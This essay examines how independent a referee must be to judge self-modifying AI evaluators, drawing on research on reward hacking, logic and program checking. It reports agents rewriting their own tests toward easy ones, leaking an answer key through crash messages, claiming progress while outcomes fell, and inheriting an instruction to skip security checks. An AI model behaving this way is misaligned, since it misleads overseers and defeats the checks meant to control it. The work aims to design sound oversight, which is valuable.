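# How external a referee must be to judge a recursive evaluator

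## What a recursive evaluator is and what a referee adds

A recursive evaluator is an AI system that judges its own outputs or its own successors, and whose judgments change how it later acts and judges. Most current examples are coding agents, programs in which a language model writes, tests and revises software. Some of these agents may also rewrite the software they run on. A referee is the person, program or body that decides whether anyone may rely on such a system's judgments of itself. The referee judges the whole loop, including the evaluator inside it, which is called the judged system.

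Users of early self-modifying programs acted as a kind of referee. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, generated and modified its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the outputs and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Pruning by hand can't keep up with current systems. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits a training script and keeps any edit that improves one validation metric. It made roughly 700 attempts and kept about 20, according to the undated essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Software now does the judging, and sometimes the same software also does the work being judged.

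### Once round the loop

For example, a coding agent might repair bugs in a company's repositories. Its harness is the code and prompts that run its language model, score it, record results and choose which version to keep. (Many papers use "scaffold" for roughly the same thing.) The agent's runtime consists of the processes, memory, files and credentials it runs with. The agent is allowed to rewrite its harness, and the same language model, under a different prompt, acts as the reviewer that approves or refuses each new version.

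In one round, the agent might read its logs and notice that it often submits a patch before running the tests. It writes a candidate harness whose prompt requires running the tests first. The current harness runs the candidate on a set of repair tasks and counts the successes. The reviewer reads the code change and the count and approves the change, and the candidate replaces the old harness. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) divide the process into much the same steps (diagnosis, proposal, evaluation, implementation) and illustrate it with an agent that has this habit of submitting untested patches.

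The process is recursive because the next round starts from the new harness, which determines what the agent sees in its logs, how it proposes changes, how it counts successes and what it shows the reviewer. If the accepted change also told the reviewer to overlook slow code, every later version gets that more lenient review. Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise and reuse the mechanism behind their later changes, and in their coding examples the acceptance criteria stay fixed and external. A recursive evaluator also revises and reuses its way of judging those changes.

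*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system close to this one. Its agent edits its own tools, prompts and core code, and a review panel can block each change before it takes effect. The panel is designed to use several models, so it is less closely tied to the agent than the reviewer above. The review logic sits in the same repository that the agent edits, under settings that protect the governing files to varying degrees. In one deployment, which had run for 161 days by August 2026, deep self-reviews kept aborting because the material for review overflowed the model's context. The agent traced the fault and rewrote the code that assembles that material, ranking files by how central they are to the rest of the program. The repair looks useful, but it also changed what the agent's own later reviews would read.

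This loop can run without changing the model's weights, so a frozen model offers little reassurance. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) hypothesizes that changing the scaffold can expand the set of changes an agent is able to make, even when the trained model stays the same. If so, an auditor needs to check more than whether the model changed.

### What happens to the evaluator

In the simplest loops, the evaluator doesn't change. *TDAD* (2026) describes a coding tool that a Claude Code agent improved over 15 iterations. The loop immediately reverted any change that failed unit tests and scored the rest on a benchmark. The evaluation script was read-only, with a checksum to expose any edit. The loop accepted four changes, and the tool went from resolving 12% of benchmark problems to 60%. Each evaluation used only 5 to 25 problems, so some of that rise may be luck, but it cannot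 come from the script becoming more lenient.

Other loops let the evaluator change along with the system. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games. For ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its playing program and the tests that grade it. Some designers want the evaluator to change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, evolves agents and their evaluators together. But when both can change, a higher score may come from a better system or an easier test, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

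One AI judge may also grade another. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents each reviewed all 117 papers that the three had produced. The reviewers' severity affected the scores more than any bias towards their own work. Kimi Code gave its own papers an average of 5.0, less than it gave either rival's papers, but was still the most lenient of the three. Replacing a judge with another developer's model may therefore remove a bias towards the judge's own work but also introduce a different grading standard.

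The bug-fixing agent and its reviewer share a model, and the agent may rewrite the harness that holds the reviewer's prompt. It is therefore safer to treat the pair as a single evaluator that changes with the system than as one AI grading another.

### How the score rises while the work stays the same

Luck alone can make a new harness look better than the old one. Suppose the agent writes ten new harnesses, each of which, like the old one, truly solves half of all repair tasks, and the loop scores each on 16 tasks. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n), here 12.5 percentage points. If the ten results are independent, the best will land about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, near 69%. The reviewer sees a jump from 50% to 69% and approves a harness that is no better than the old one. With 256 tasks, the best result would be about 55%.

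The calculation is only a guide, because real rewrites resemble one another, but the measured effect is similar in size. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) defines inflation as a program's score on the selection tasks minus its accuracy on held-out ones. In a pre-registered study, the final program's inflation was 13 to 20 points when a loop reused a 16-item set and 1 to 5 points when the set had 256 items.

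A larger task set does not help when the author and the judge misunderstand the task in the same way. Suppose the model treats an error as fixed once the error message is silenced. It will write such repairs, write tests that reward them, and approve them in review. Guo and colleagues saw the general pattern across seven models and five games. All 35 unprotected runs ended with a self-awarded score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random play on a hidden evaluation. In one Breakout run, the hidden score fell from 17.6 to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and fell again to 12.2, while the pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 1.00. This can happen without cheating, because an agent that optimises its own tests can drift towards easy ones.

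The reviewer's standard can also slip. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly retrained small code models on programs that the models had written and, in some runs, had also reviewed. Under a simple accept-or-reject self-review, acceptance scores rose while correctness on benchmarks fell. Some runs filtered the code with fixed quality rules and compilers, which don't test whether code does the right thing. These external checks sometimes slowed the decline, but the runs still ended below their starting point. The parallel with the bug-fixing agent is partial, because retraining changed the models' weights, not a harness.

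### Five places to put a referee

A referee can stand at several distances from the agent. Each step outward removes something that the two had in common.

| Placement | For the bug-fixing agent | What the two still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same context | The agent reviews its rewrite in the session where it wrote it | Everything, including the reasoning behind the rewrite |
| Separate process, same machine | A fresh session or a scoring script runs alongside the agent | Disk, operating system, often credentials |
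| Separate machine, same team | The team runs a scoring server to which the agent has no login | The engineers who administer both, and their deadline |
| Separate team, same company | An internal audit group owns the server and the tasks | Management, budget, an interest in shipping |
| Separate organisation | An outside body holds the tasks and gives the verdict | Whatever access and funding the company grants |

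A model seems to review work better outside the session that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gave a model only the finished artifact, in a new session with no history of how it was made. This worked better than repeated review in the original session, which showed no clear gain over a single pass (p = 0.11). In *Adversarial Review* (2026), the pass rate on a coding benchmark was 77% with one separate reviewer call and 75% with two independent reviewers, both within noise of the rate for code written once with no review. The two results are compatible because the first paper compares ways of reviewing, while the second measures whether review improves the final program. Together they suggest that putting a second copy of the same judge in a separate context helps only modestly.

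A referee's separation from the agent matters more for controlling the agent than for understanding its work. In Ouroboros, a supervisor process handles the operator's stop command before the agent's normal processing and then terminates the agent's whole process tree. The agent also cannot raise the spending limit with its ordinary tools. Both controls work without assessing code quality.

### The three parts of "external"

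The table describes where a referee runs and who employs it. Whether the referee is external in the sense that matters depends on three properties, and a referee can lack any of them however separate it is from the evaluator.

It needs its own information, meaning evidence that the judged system neither produced nor selected. Guo and colleagues state the reason as an inequality. Let α be the chance that a gate rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. For any gate that sees only what the agent sees,

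α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that harmless and harmful changes assign to the same observable event. If the two kinds of change look nearly alike from inside, with an illustrative TV of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. A coin toss gives 1. The limit is conditional: where the agent's own evidence does separate good changes from bad ones, an internal gate can work well.

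A referee needs its own permissions, so that the system it judges cannot alter the referee's cases, code or records, or read more of them than the referee releases. It also needs its own failure authority, meaning the power to define failure, declare it and impose consequences, such as blocking a version or halting a run. An outside laboratory that can veto a release but reads only the agent's own logs lacks information. An audit team may have secret tasks and a locked server, but it lacks authority if it reports to a manager who can ignore its findings.

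Guo and colleagues tested two versions of a referee. The full design, SEAL, plays the current program and the candidate on hidden games and compares their average scores, b and c respectively. It accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ, where δ is a small allowance for noise, and otherwise restores the previous program and the previous tests together. The agent learns only "accept" or "reject". The second version, the "leaky anchor", used the same hidden games and had the same power to reject, but showed the agent the numerical scores after a rejection. Of the three, the leaky anchor had its own information and its own authority, but only part of its permissions.

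With Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the average Breakout score was 35.1 under the sealed referee, 12.7 under the leaky one and 19.1 with no referee. For GPT-5.5, the averages were 15.2, 8.3 and 7.4. Each is an average of three runs, and the ranges are wide and overlap. When an agent can read the score, it starts optimizing for it. The leaky referee did worse than the sealed one for five of the six models. Compared with no referee, it was worse for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, only slightly better for GPT-5.5 and clearly better for the other four.

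### How much separation people ask for

One position is that an internal evaluator suffices if it can be checked against an anchor, a set of cases with known answers obtained without the judged system. SEAL comes close to this. The agent keeps writing and using its own tests, while a small fixed audit on the harness side, with no human and no second model, guards against clear regressions. SEAL beat the unprotected loop for all six models on Breakout. However, much of the benefit seems to need no outside information. In a SEAL pilot on four models, with the number of proposals equalised, the average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could trigger a rollback, and 15.4 under SEAL. An anchor can also mislead. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its hidden deployment score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

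Others want the referee kept outside the runtime. The undated blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that agent and verifier must stay separate for now, because a score stops being evidence once the agent can edit whatever produces it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets a rule that the system never edits its own judge. It also describes an agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge benchmark that built a solver designed to crash so that the error messages would leak the answer key. The agent exploited a channel between its own process and the grader's, without editing anything. Defenders of anchoring can answer that SEAL is sealed too, which narrows the dispute to whether secrecy inside a shared harness will hold against a capable agent.

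The case for a separate organisation is that a locked server restrains the agent but not the people who run it. The company that owns both can still lower the threshold, rerun the test until it passes, or ship over an objection. But outsiders know the system less well, work more slowly and see only what the company lets them see, so some proposals call for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company with nearly the same access as employees. How external the referee must be may depend on how much harm a wrong approval would do. Pu and colleagues observe that regression tests and a proven way to restore the old version can suffice for software changes in an isolated setting, whereas changes that are harder to reverse need stronger external evidence and explicit authorisation. The bug-fixing agent could fall into either category, depending on whether its patches wait in a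 test repository or go straight to customers.

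## What a system can establish about itself

Theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limit a system's ability to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The claim that no system can judge itself usually rests on these theorems, but they don't limit a system's ability to run tests and count failures. Computer scientists have since shown that a small program can catch the errors of a far more powerful one by querying it.

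### What Gödel and Löb ruled out

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all explicit enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can do a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns only derivations within that system. Mathematicians can still establish the consistency of many such systems by other arguments.

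In Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, Gödel's method yields a sentence G that is equivalent to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and the system can prove that if-then statement itself. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could then prove that G has no proof. That is equivalent to G, so the system would have proved G, which a consistent system cannot do.

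A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything from its contradiction, including that it is consistent. The textbook chapter *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that such a proof would give no reason to believe the system. A reviewer's verdict that it is reliable would have the same defect, since an unreliable reviewer could return it too. A stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one consistent, but anyone who doubts the weaker system has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger.

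Martin Löb proved a related result in 1955. Write □A for "the system can prove A", and ⊢ for what the system does prove. Then

if ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. If a system could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false. Gödel's result is the special case in which A is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

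Löb's proof relies on a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then A". Suppose S has a proof. The system can then also prove that S has a proof, and from these two it can prove A. A follows by the assumption that a proof of A makes A true. The system has now derived A from the supposition that S has a proof, and that derivation is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, A follows without the supposition.

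Both theorems are about proofs, but the bug-fixing agent's harness takes a measurement when it tries a patch on fresh tasks and counts the successes. Logic does not prevent a system from measuring itself. The measurement may mislead because there are too few tasks, or because the same misunderstanding shaped both the patch and the tests. These are ordinary problems with evidence and do not depend on Gödel's theorem.

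### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

The theorems do cause trouble for an agent that insists on proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an agent that acts only once it has proved the action safe, and that wants to hand over to a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The agent cannot list in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe, because the successor will act only on a proof of safety. This assumes that what the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that action safe.

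The agent could approve a successor whose weaker axioms it can prove sound, but then each generation would reason from a weaker set than the one before. In the opposite pattern, called "tiling", each agent approves another like itself. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* finds that, in one logical model, a naively designed agent either cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites or reasons so loosely that it can put off an important task forever.

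As one remedy, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that it becomes a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions one at a time, rather than vouch for every judgment its successor might make. For a program that modifies itself, the paper suggests restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. In the running example, a candidate harness could propose patches and arguments for them, but only code that the agent cannot edit could merge the patches.

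Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle still matters. According to LessWrong's *Löb's theorem*, it was a major focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from about 2011 to 2016 and became much less important after Scott Garrabrant's logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without waiting for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) still finds the obstacle in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies, and proposes two replacements. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, would prefer to assume a "fixed meta level", a top layer of the learning algorithm that never changes while everything beneath it grows more capable. Demski warns in *Understanding Trust* that we generally can't show that a desirable property passes from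 an agent to its successor on its own, because the argument depends on other properties that must also pass on.

Today's coding agents don't prove anything before they install a new harness, so Löb's theorem doesn't constrain them directly. But the theorem does show the weakness in arguing, as people also do informally, that a new version deserves trust because the old version, which reasons the same way, approves of the new version's reasoning.

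### What the Gödel machine takes as given

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-judging system that works within these limits. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the program and tries to prove that running one now will bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Once it finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

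Keeping the current program means continuing to search and perhaps finding something better. A rewrite that passes has therefore been proved better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The proofs are trivial to check because the searcher can extend a proof only with an axiom or a valid inference from earlier lines.

The evaluator here sits entirely inside the program that it may rewrite, but its proofs start from axioms that the designer supplies. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as reward, what the environment may do and what the initial program is. The goal also comes from outside; *2006* (2007), a short later overview, calls it a "user-defined utility function". The machine can prove that a rewrite serves this goal, but not that the goal is what its user wanted or that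 the real hardware behaves as the axioms describe.

One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of memory read "11". He assumes for the example that only external input can change those bits. If the machine's own program could write to them, it might validly prove that a rewrite which sets the bits earns more reward, even though the rewrite would be useless. So even a machine that must prove its rewrites are improvements needs someone else to keep a small part of its memory out of its reach.

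Because it requires proof, the Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove within its time and memory. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, who argues that humans can't do much either where no proof exists. But engineers often adopt unproved changes because they did well in tests, and the Gödel machine's practical descendants do the same. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, studies coding agents that edit their own codebases. It finds that an agent's benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate its potential for further self-improvement, so it judges an agent by how its descendants score. This method uses estimates instead of proofs, and the benchmark still comes from outside the agent.

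Proof remains useful for narrower claims. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built an agent runtime in Lean 4, a programming language with a small built-in kernel that checks mathematical proofs. Agents can add their own tools to the runtime, but a change that breaks a proved property will not build. One theorem guarantees that an agent never grants a new child agent more authority than it has. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, because the proof concerns one property of the code and doesn't try to show that the kernel checking it is sound.

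Eisenach and colleagues list what each guarantee rests on. Their theorem that file tools stay inside an agent's directories covers only the text of a file path. The program checks symbolic links, which redirect one path to another, as it runs. The build process, not a theorem, prevents agents from forging permission tokens. The guarantee that an edit can be undone assumes that the storage system returns the bytes it was given. A referee for the bug-fixing agent could ask for a similar list, but would still have to check separately whether the patches are good.

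### Checking a program by questioning it

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, took a different approach. They asked how to tell whether a program's answer is right this time, without proving anything about the program in general. Let P be a program that is supposed to solve some problem. In the definition given in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a set of course notes, a checker is an algorithm that interacts with P and meets two conditions:

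- if P is correct on every input, the checker declares it correct on the input at hand;
- if P is wrong on the input at hand, the checker declares it buggy with enormous probability.

If P is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict. The guarantee is therefore narrower than that of formal verification, which proves in advance that a program is correct on all inputs. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, draws this contrast and notes that the checker runs the suspect program itself on related inputs.

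A checker can use a faulty program's own answers to expose its faults, as Blum and Kannan's example of graph isomorphism shows. Two networks are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a program P answers that networks G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct P answers yes exactly when the checker chose G. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so P's answer matches the choice only half the time. Twenty such questions will almost certainly expose the mistake. If P instead answers that G and H are isomorphic, the checker can use further questions to work out the relabelling and then verify it directly.

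The definition needs one more condition, because otherwise a second copy of P could serve as its checker. The copy would repeat the calculation, make the same mistake and confirm the wrong answer. Blum and Kannan therefore require the checker's running time, excluding the time P takes to answer, to grow more slowly than P's. This forces the checker to use a different method from P, though their errors may still be correlated. The reviewer in the running example fails this condition because it is the same model with another prompt, doing much the same kind of reasoning.

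Blum and Kannan also treat P as a fixed program, whose answer to a question doesn't depend on the questions before it. An agent that keeps logs and rewrites itself is harder to check, because it could adapt its answers to the examination. The coin test still works on such an agent, since remembering past coins doesn't help it guess a fresh one, but other checkers may fail.

### Freivalds' test and private randomness

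Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test in the 1970s that is simple enough to do by hand. A program receives two matrices A and B and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If AB = C, the two results always agree.

Take

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

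where the semicolon separates the rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50]. Suppose the program returns C = [19 22; 43 51], with one entry too high by 1. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

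Half the vectors catch this error, and at least half catch any error in matrices of any size. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some column j. The test misses the error only if Dr = 0. Hold every entry of r fixed except the jth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes Dr, so at most one of the two values can make Dr zero. So each random vector misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty independent vectors all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

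Checking the answer also takes much less computation than calculating it. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A round of the test takes about 3 million, so twenty rounds take about 60 million. The test works without any knowledge of how the program found its answer or whether the answer was meant to deceive.

The test's reliability depends on when the program learns r. Suppose it knows beforehand that the checker will use (1, 1). It can then return C = [19 22; 48 45], which is wrong in both entries of the second row. The test passes because 48 + 45 and 43 + 50 both equal 93, and it will pass twenty times if the checker uses that vector twenty times. Using twenty different vectors doesn't help if the program knows them all and the matrices have more than twenty columns, because some wrong C will still pass every round. The one-in-a-million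 bound then no longer holds, even though the checker's code hasn't changed.

The vectors need to stay secret only until the program has committed to an answer. After that, the referee can publish them, and anyone can repeat the check. For the bug-fixing agent, this suggests drawing random test inputs after the patch is final, from a source that the agent can neither read nor predict. That source can't be a random seed stored in the repository or a generator whose internal state the agent's process can inspect. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, showing the agent numerical scores similarly weakened a referee, even though its hidden games stayed the same.

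Checks that take this little computation exist only for problems with a suitable structure. Sorting is one example, because a referee can confirm that a list is in order and contains the original items without knowing how the program sorted it. There is no such check for whether a patch fixes a bug without breaking anything that customers rely on, because no short formula defines the right answer. A referee can use Freivalds' test on a patch to a matrix library, but for most patches it can use only the rule about secrecy.

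### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers raise a recursive version of the problem. A compiler translates source code into an executable program, and many compilers translate their own source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed that an attacker can alter a compiler's executable so that it inserts the same alteration whenever it compiles its own clean source. Reading that source therefore can't reveal the attack.

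Rebuilding the compiler with itself only reproduces the problem. David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Here X is the suspect executable, S is its published source code, and T is the second compiler.

1. Compile S with X and check that the output is identical to X. This confirms that X can reproduce itself from S.
2. Compile S with T. The result, X₁, will differ from X byte for byte, because T generates different machine code. But if T translates S correctly, X₁ behaves as S prescribes.
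3. Compile S again, this time with X₁. Call the result X₂. Since X₁ behaves as S prescribes, X₂ should be exactly what an honest copy of the suspect compiler would produce from S.
4. Compare X₂ with X, byte for byte.

If X₂ matches X, then X corresponds to its source code, S. If X contains an alteration that S lacks, X₂ won't contain it, and the two will differ. Wheeler tried the method on GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, and on a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

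The second compiler, T, must translate this source file correctly and must not contain a matching attack that recognises S. T may be slow, generate clumsy code, or fail on other programs. It may even be malicious, as long as its malicious code doesn't affect this compilation. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in coordinated ways. The defender can make that harder by choosing a T with a separate history, or by repeating the procedure with several different compilers.

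The method also requires the compiler to produce the same bytes from the same source each time. A stray timestamp can make the comparison fail even when there is no attacker. A match establishes only that the executable corresponds to the source. Any back door in the source will also be in the executable, so someone still has to read the code.

Self-modifying agents can pass on a flaw in a similar way. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which a meta-agent modifies both a task agent and its own improvement procedure. Some benchmark tasks involved self-signed security certificates, which led the meta-agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Unlike Thompson's alteration, this instruction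 could be read by anyone who looked.

Diverse double-compiling can't show that a language model is free of such habits, because a model's output has no single correct sequence of bytes. But it does work for the deterministic parts of a harness. If the bug-fixing agent builds the program that runs its own tests, a second set of build tools can confirm that the running program matches the code the referee has read.

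### A referee in the same world

Textbook models usually separate an agent from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between them. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation. It models the agent as a computation with limited time and space, which the environment runs and can modify. Researchers call this situation embedded agency, and it applies to referees too. A referee also runs on some machine, reads its evidence through some channel, and depends on people whom others can persuade.

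No referee is therefore completely external. Freivalds' checker needs a random number generator and a processor that multiplies correctly. Wheeler's procedure needs an operating system that reports file contents accurately and a comparison program that works correctly. If the judged system can alter any of these, the guarantees no longer hold, even when the mathematics is sound. A designer can identify the few things a particular check depends on and keep the judged system from altering them. For a matrix product, these are some random bits, a few lines of code and the hardware that runs them. The checker can be far less capable than the program it checks, and it can run on the same machine if the program can't interfere with any of these.

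The bug-fixing agent may need less separation than the slogan about self-judgment implies, but it needs some. Each method that works depends on something the system under judgment did not supply: the Gödel machine's axioms and utility function, the checker's coin tosses, or Wheeler's second compiler. This outside input doesn't have to be large, sophisticated or controlled by another organisation. But most repairs to real software have no formula that settles what counts as correct, so a few random bits won't be enough, and the input has to include evidence about whether the repair works.

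## Evidence the judged system did not supply

The bug-fixing agent's reviewer sees only what the agent or its current harness provides. A second reader can study this material more carefully but won't find facts it leaves out, such as whether customers still report the same bug.

### What a careful reader can't recover

Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero if B doesn't change the odds of A at all. Let Q be the quality of the agent's work, X the agent's account of that work, and V the verdict of a referee who sees only X. Then, by the data-processing inequality,

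I(Q; V) ≤ I(Q; X).

If the verdict depends on quality only through the account, it can't carry more information about quality than the account does, however capable the referee is. General knowledge of programming helps a referee interpret the account but doesn't lift this limit, because it isn't evidence about these particular repairs. The limit is lifted when the referee also finds out, for example, whether the repaired program crashed last night.

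The limit depends on what the account contains. If the account includes a complete patch with a visible mistake, a better reader can find it. If the account is only a claim of success from an agent that always claims success, I(Q; X) = 0 and the referee can only guess.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) applies this reasoning to a model that criticises its own output. Suppose the critiques relate to correctness only through the output and the model's blind spots. Then a hundred critiques together provide no more information about correctness than knowing the blind spots would, and each further approval raises confidence without adding evidence. Under one of the paper's bounds, if a reviewer accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.99, which raises a belief of 50% to about 50.3%. The paper is a preprint that has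 not been peer reviewed, and its limit doesn't cover evaluators that run tests or consult outside records.

Models often fail to make full use of the evidence they have. Brilliant cites experiments by Tsui in which 14 models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output, although they could correct identical errors in external text. Inserting "Wait" into the model's reasoning cut this failure rate by 89.3%. The *Cross-Context Review* results suggest that a fresh session with the same model may help in a similar way, by making better use of the evidence in the account, though it adds no new evidence.

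### An evaluator that looks at outcomes

An out-of-band evaluator runs separately from the agent and checks what happened in the world, without reading the agent's transcript (the record of its messages and actions). *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compares such an evaluator with two that depend on what the agent wrote. In the experiment, an agent edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors in an isolated container that the agent couldn't reach. It calculated signups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear call to action, the page size, the number of signup steps, and the length of the text.

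In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a gate kept or reverted it. One gate relied on the agent's own report. Another was a stronger model that read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was prompted to reject by default. The out-of-band gate kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each gate had three runs of six cycles, and the site began with 33.3 signups on average.

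| Gate | Changes kept, of 18 | Kept changes that lowered signups | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 9 | 4 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, including 30 in which signups fell or stayed level, so its claims carried no information. In one run under the first gate, simpler steps and a clearer page raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer quotes and an extra form field and reported three more improvements, but its changes reduced signups to 91.

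The stronger model was better at telling helpful changes from harmful ones, but it still rejected three of the eight changes that raised signups and once approved a tidy new banner and list of benefits that reduced signups by 23 because they made the page heavier. The model could work out the page's size from the files, but nothing in them showed how visitors would respond to it.

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because that gate keeps only changes that raise signups. In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The same model judge kept no useless changes. The gate that relied on the agent's report still accepted every change, and half of them were useless.

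Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether a change had passed, without the signup figures. Final signups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 when the agent saw the figures. Most of the benefit seems to come from which changes the gate keeps rather than from what the agent learns from the figures, though three runs can't rule out a smaller effect from the figures.

The pilot covers one open-ended task and one agent model. The researchers chose how strongly each feature affected signups, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to real visitors. Real signups also arrive late and vary by chance, whereas the simulator returned results immediately and without noise. A single outcome can also mislead. When the agent removed the email-verification step, the simulator counted seven more signups, but the model judge rejected the change, arguably correctly, because it would only add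 unverified ones.

The idea came from a real web service, where an agent loop judged its own progress over six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. Once the verdict depended on outcomes, the agent switched from writing analyses to shipping changes. Park and Choi warn that this single case cannot establish causality, and they use it only to motivate their pilot.

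### Four sources compared

A referee for the bug-fixing agent could draw on the agent's transcript, the state of the software and its users, cases with known answers, or human judgment.

| Source | Cost | Delay | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | Almost none, since it already exists | None | The agent chooses what goes in, and a plausible account can hide a bad repair |
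| The state of the world | Separate access to records, and a measure suited to the service | Minutes for a stored file, weeks for customers' behaviour | Chance variation, other causes, or a measure that is too narrow |
| Cases with known answers | People must establish each answer once | Usually minutes or hours per version | The cases differ from current work, contain errors, or lose value with reuse |
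| Human judgment | Skilled time for every verdict | Hours or days | People tire, favour plausible work, and may see only the agent's summary |

A model can gather evidence from the world even while it judges its own work. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as agent and evaluator, and gave the evaluator tools to open files and query application records. On 600 workflow tasks, the outputs the evaluator selected passed 37.0% of the time with these inspections and 34.3% when it had only the records of the agent's attempts. Each figure averages three runs that varied by nearly two points, so luck may explain part of the difference. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. It may also miss delayed effects and records it can't open.

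External scores made a larger difference. Lin and colleagues ran the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine with and without access to benchmark scores. It passed 42.6% of tasks with them and 31.8% when it relied on its own observations. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the search chose its final outputs using the same scores used to grade them.

A gate based on real outcomes can also be too strict. If it requires an immediate improvement, it will reject routine maintenance and changes that make things slightly worse now but allow a larger improvement later. Park and Choi suggest imposing such a rule only after a long period without progress. They also point out that each service needs its own measure, so the effort makes most sense for long-running loops.

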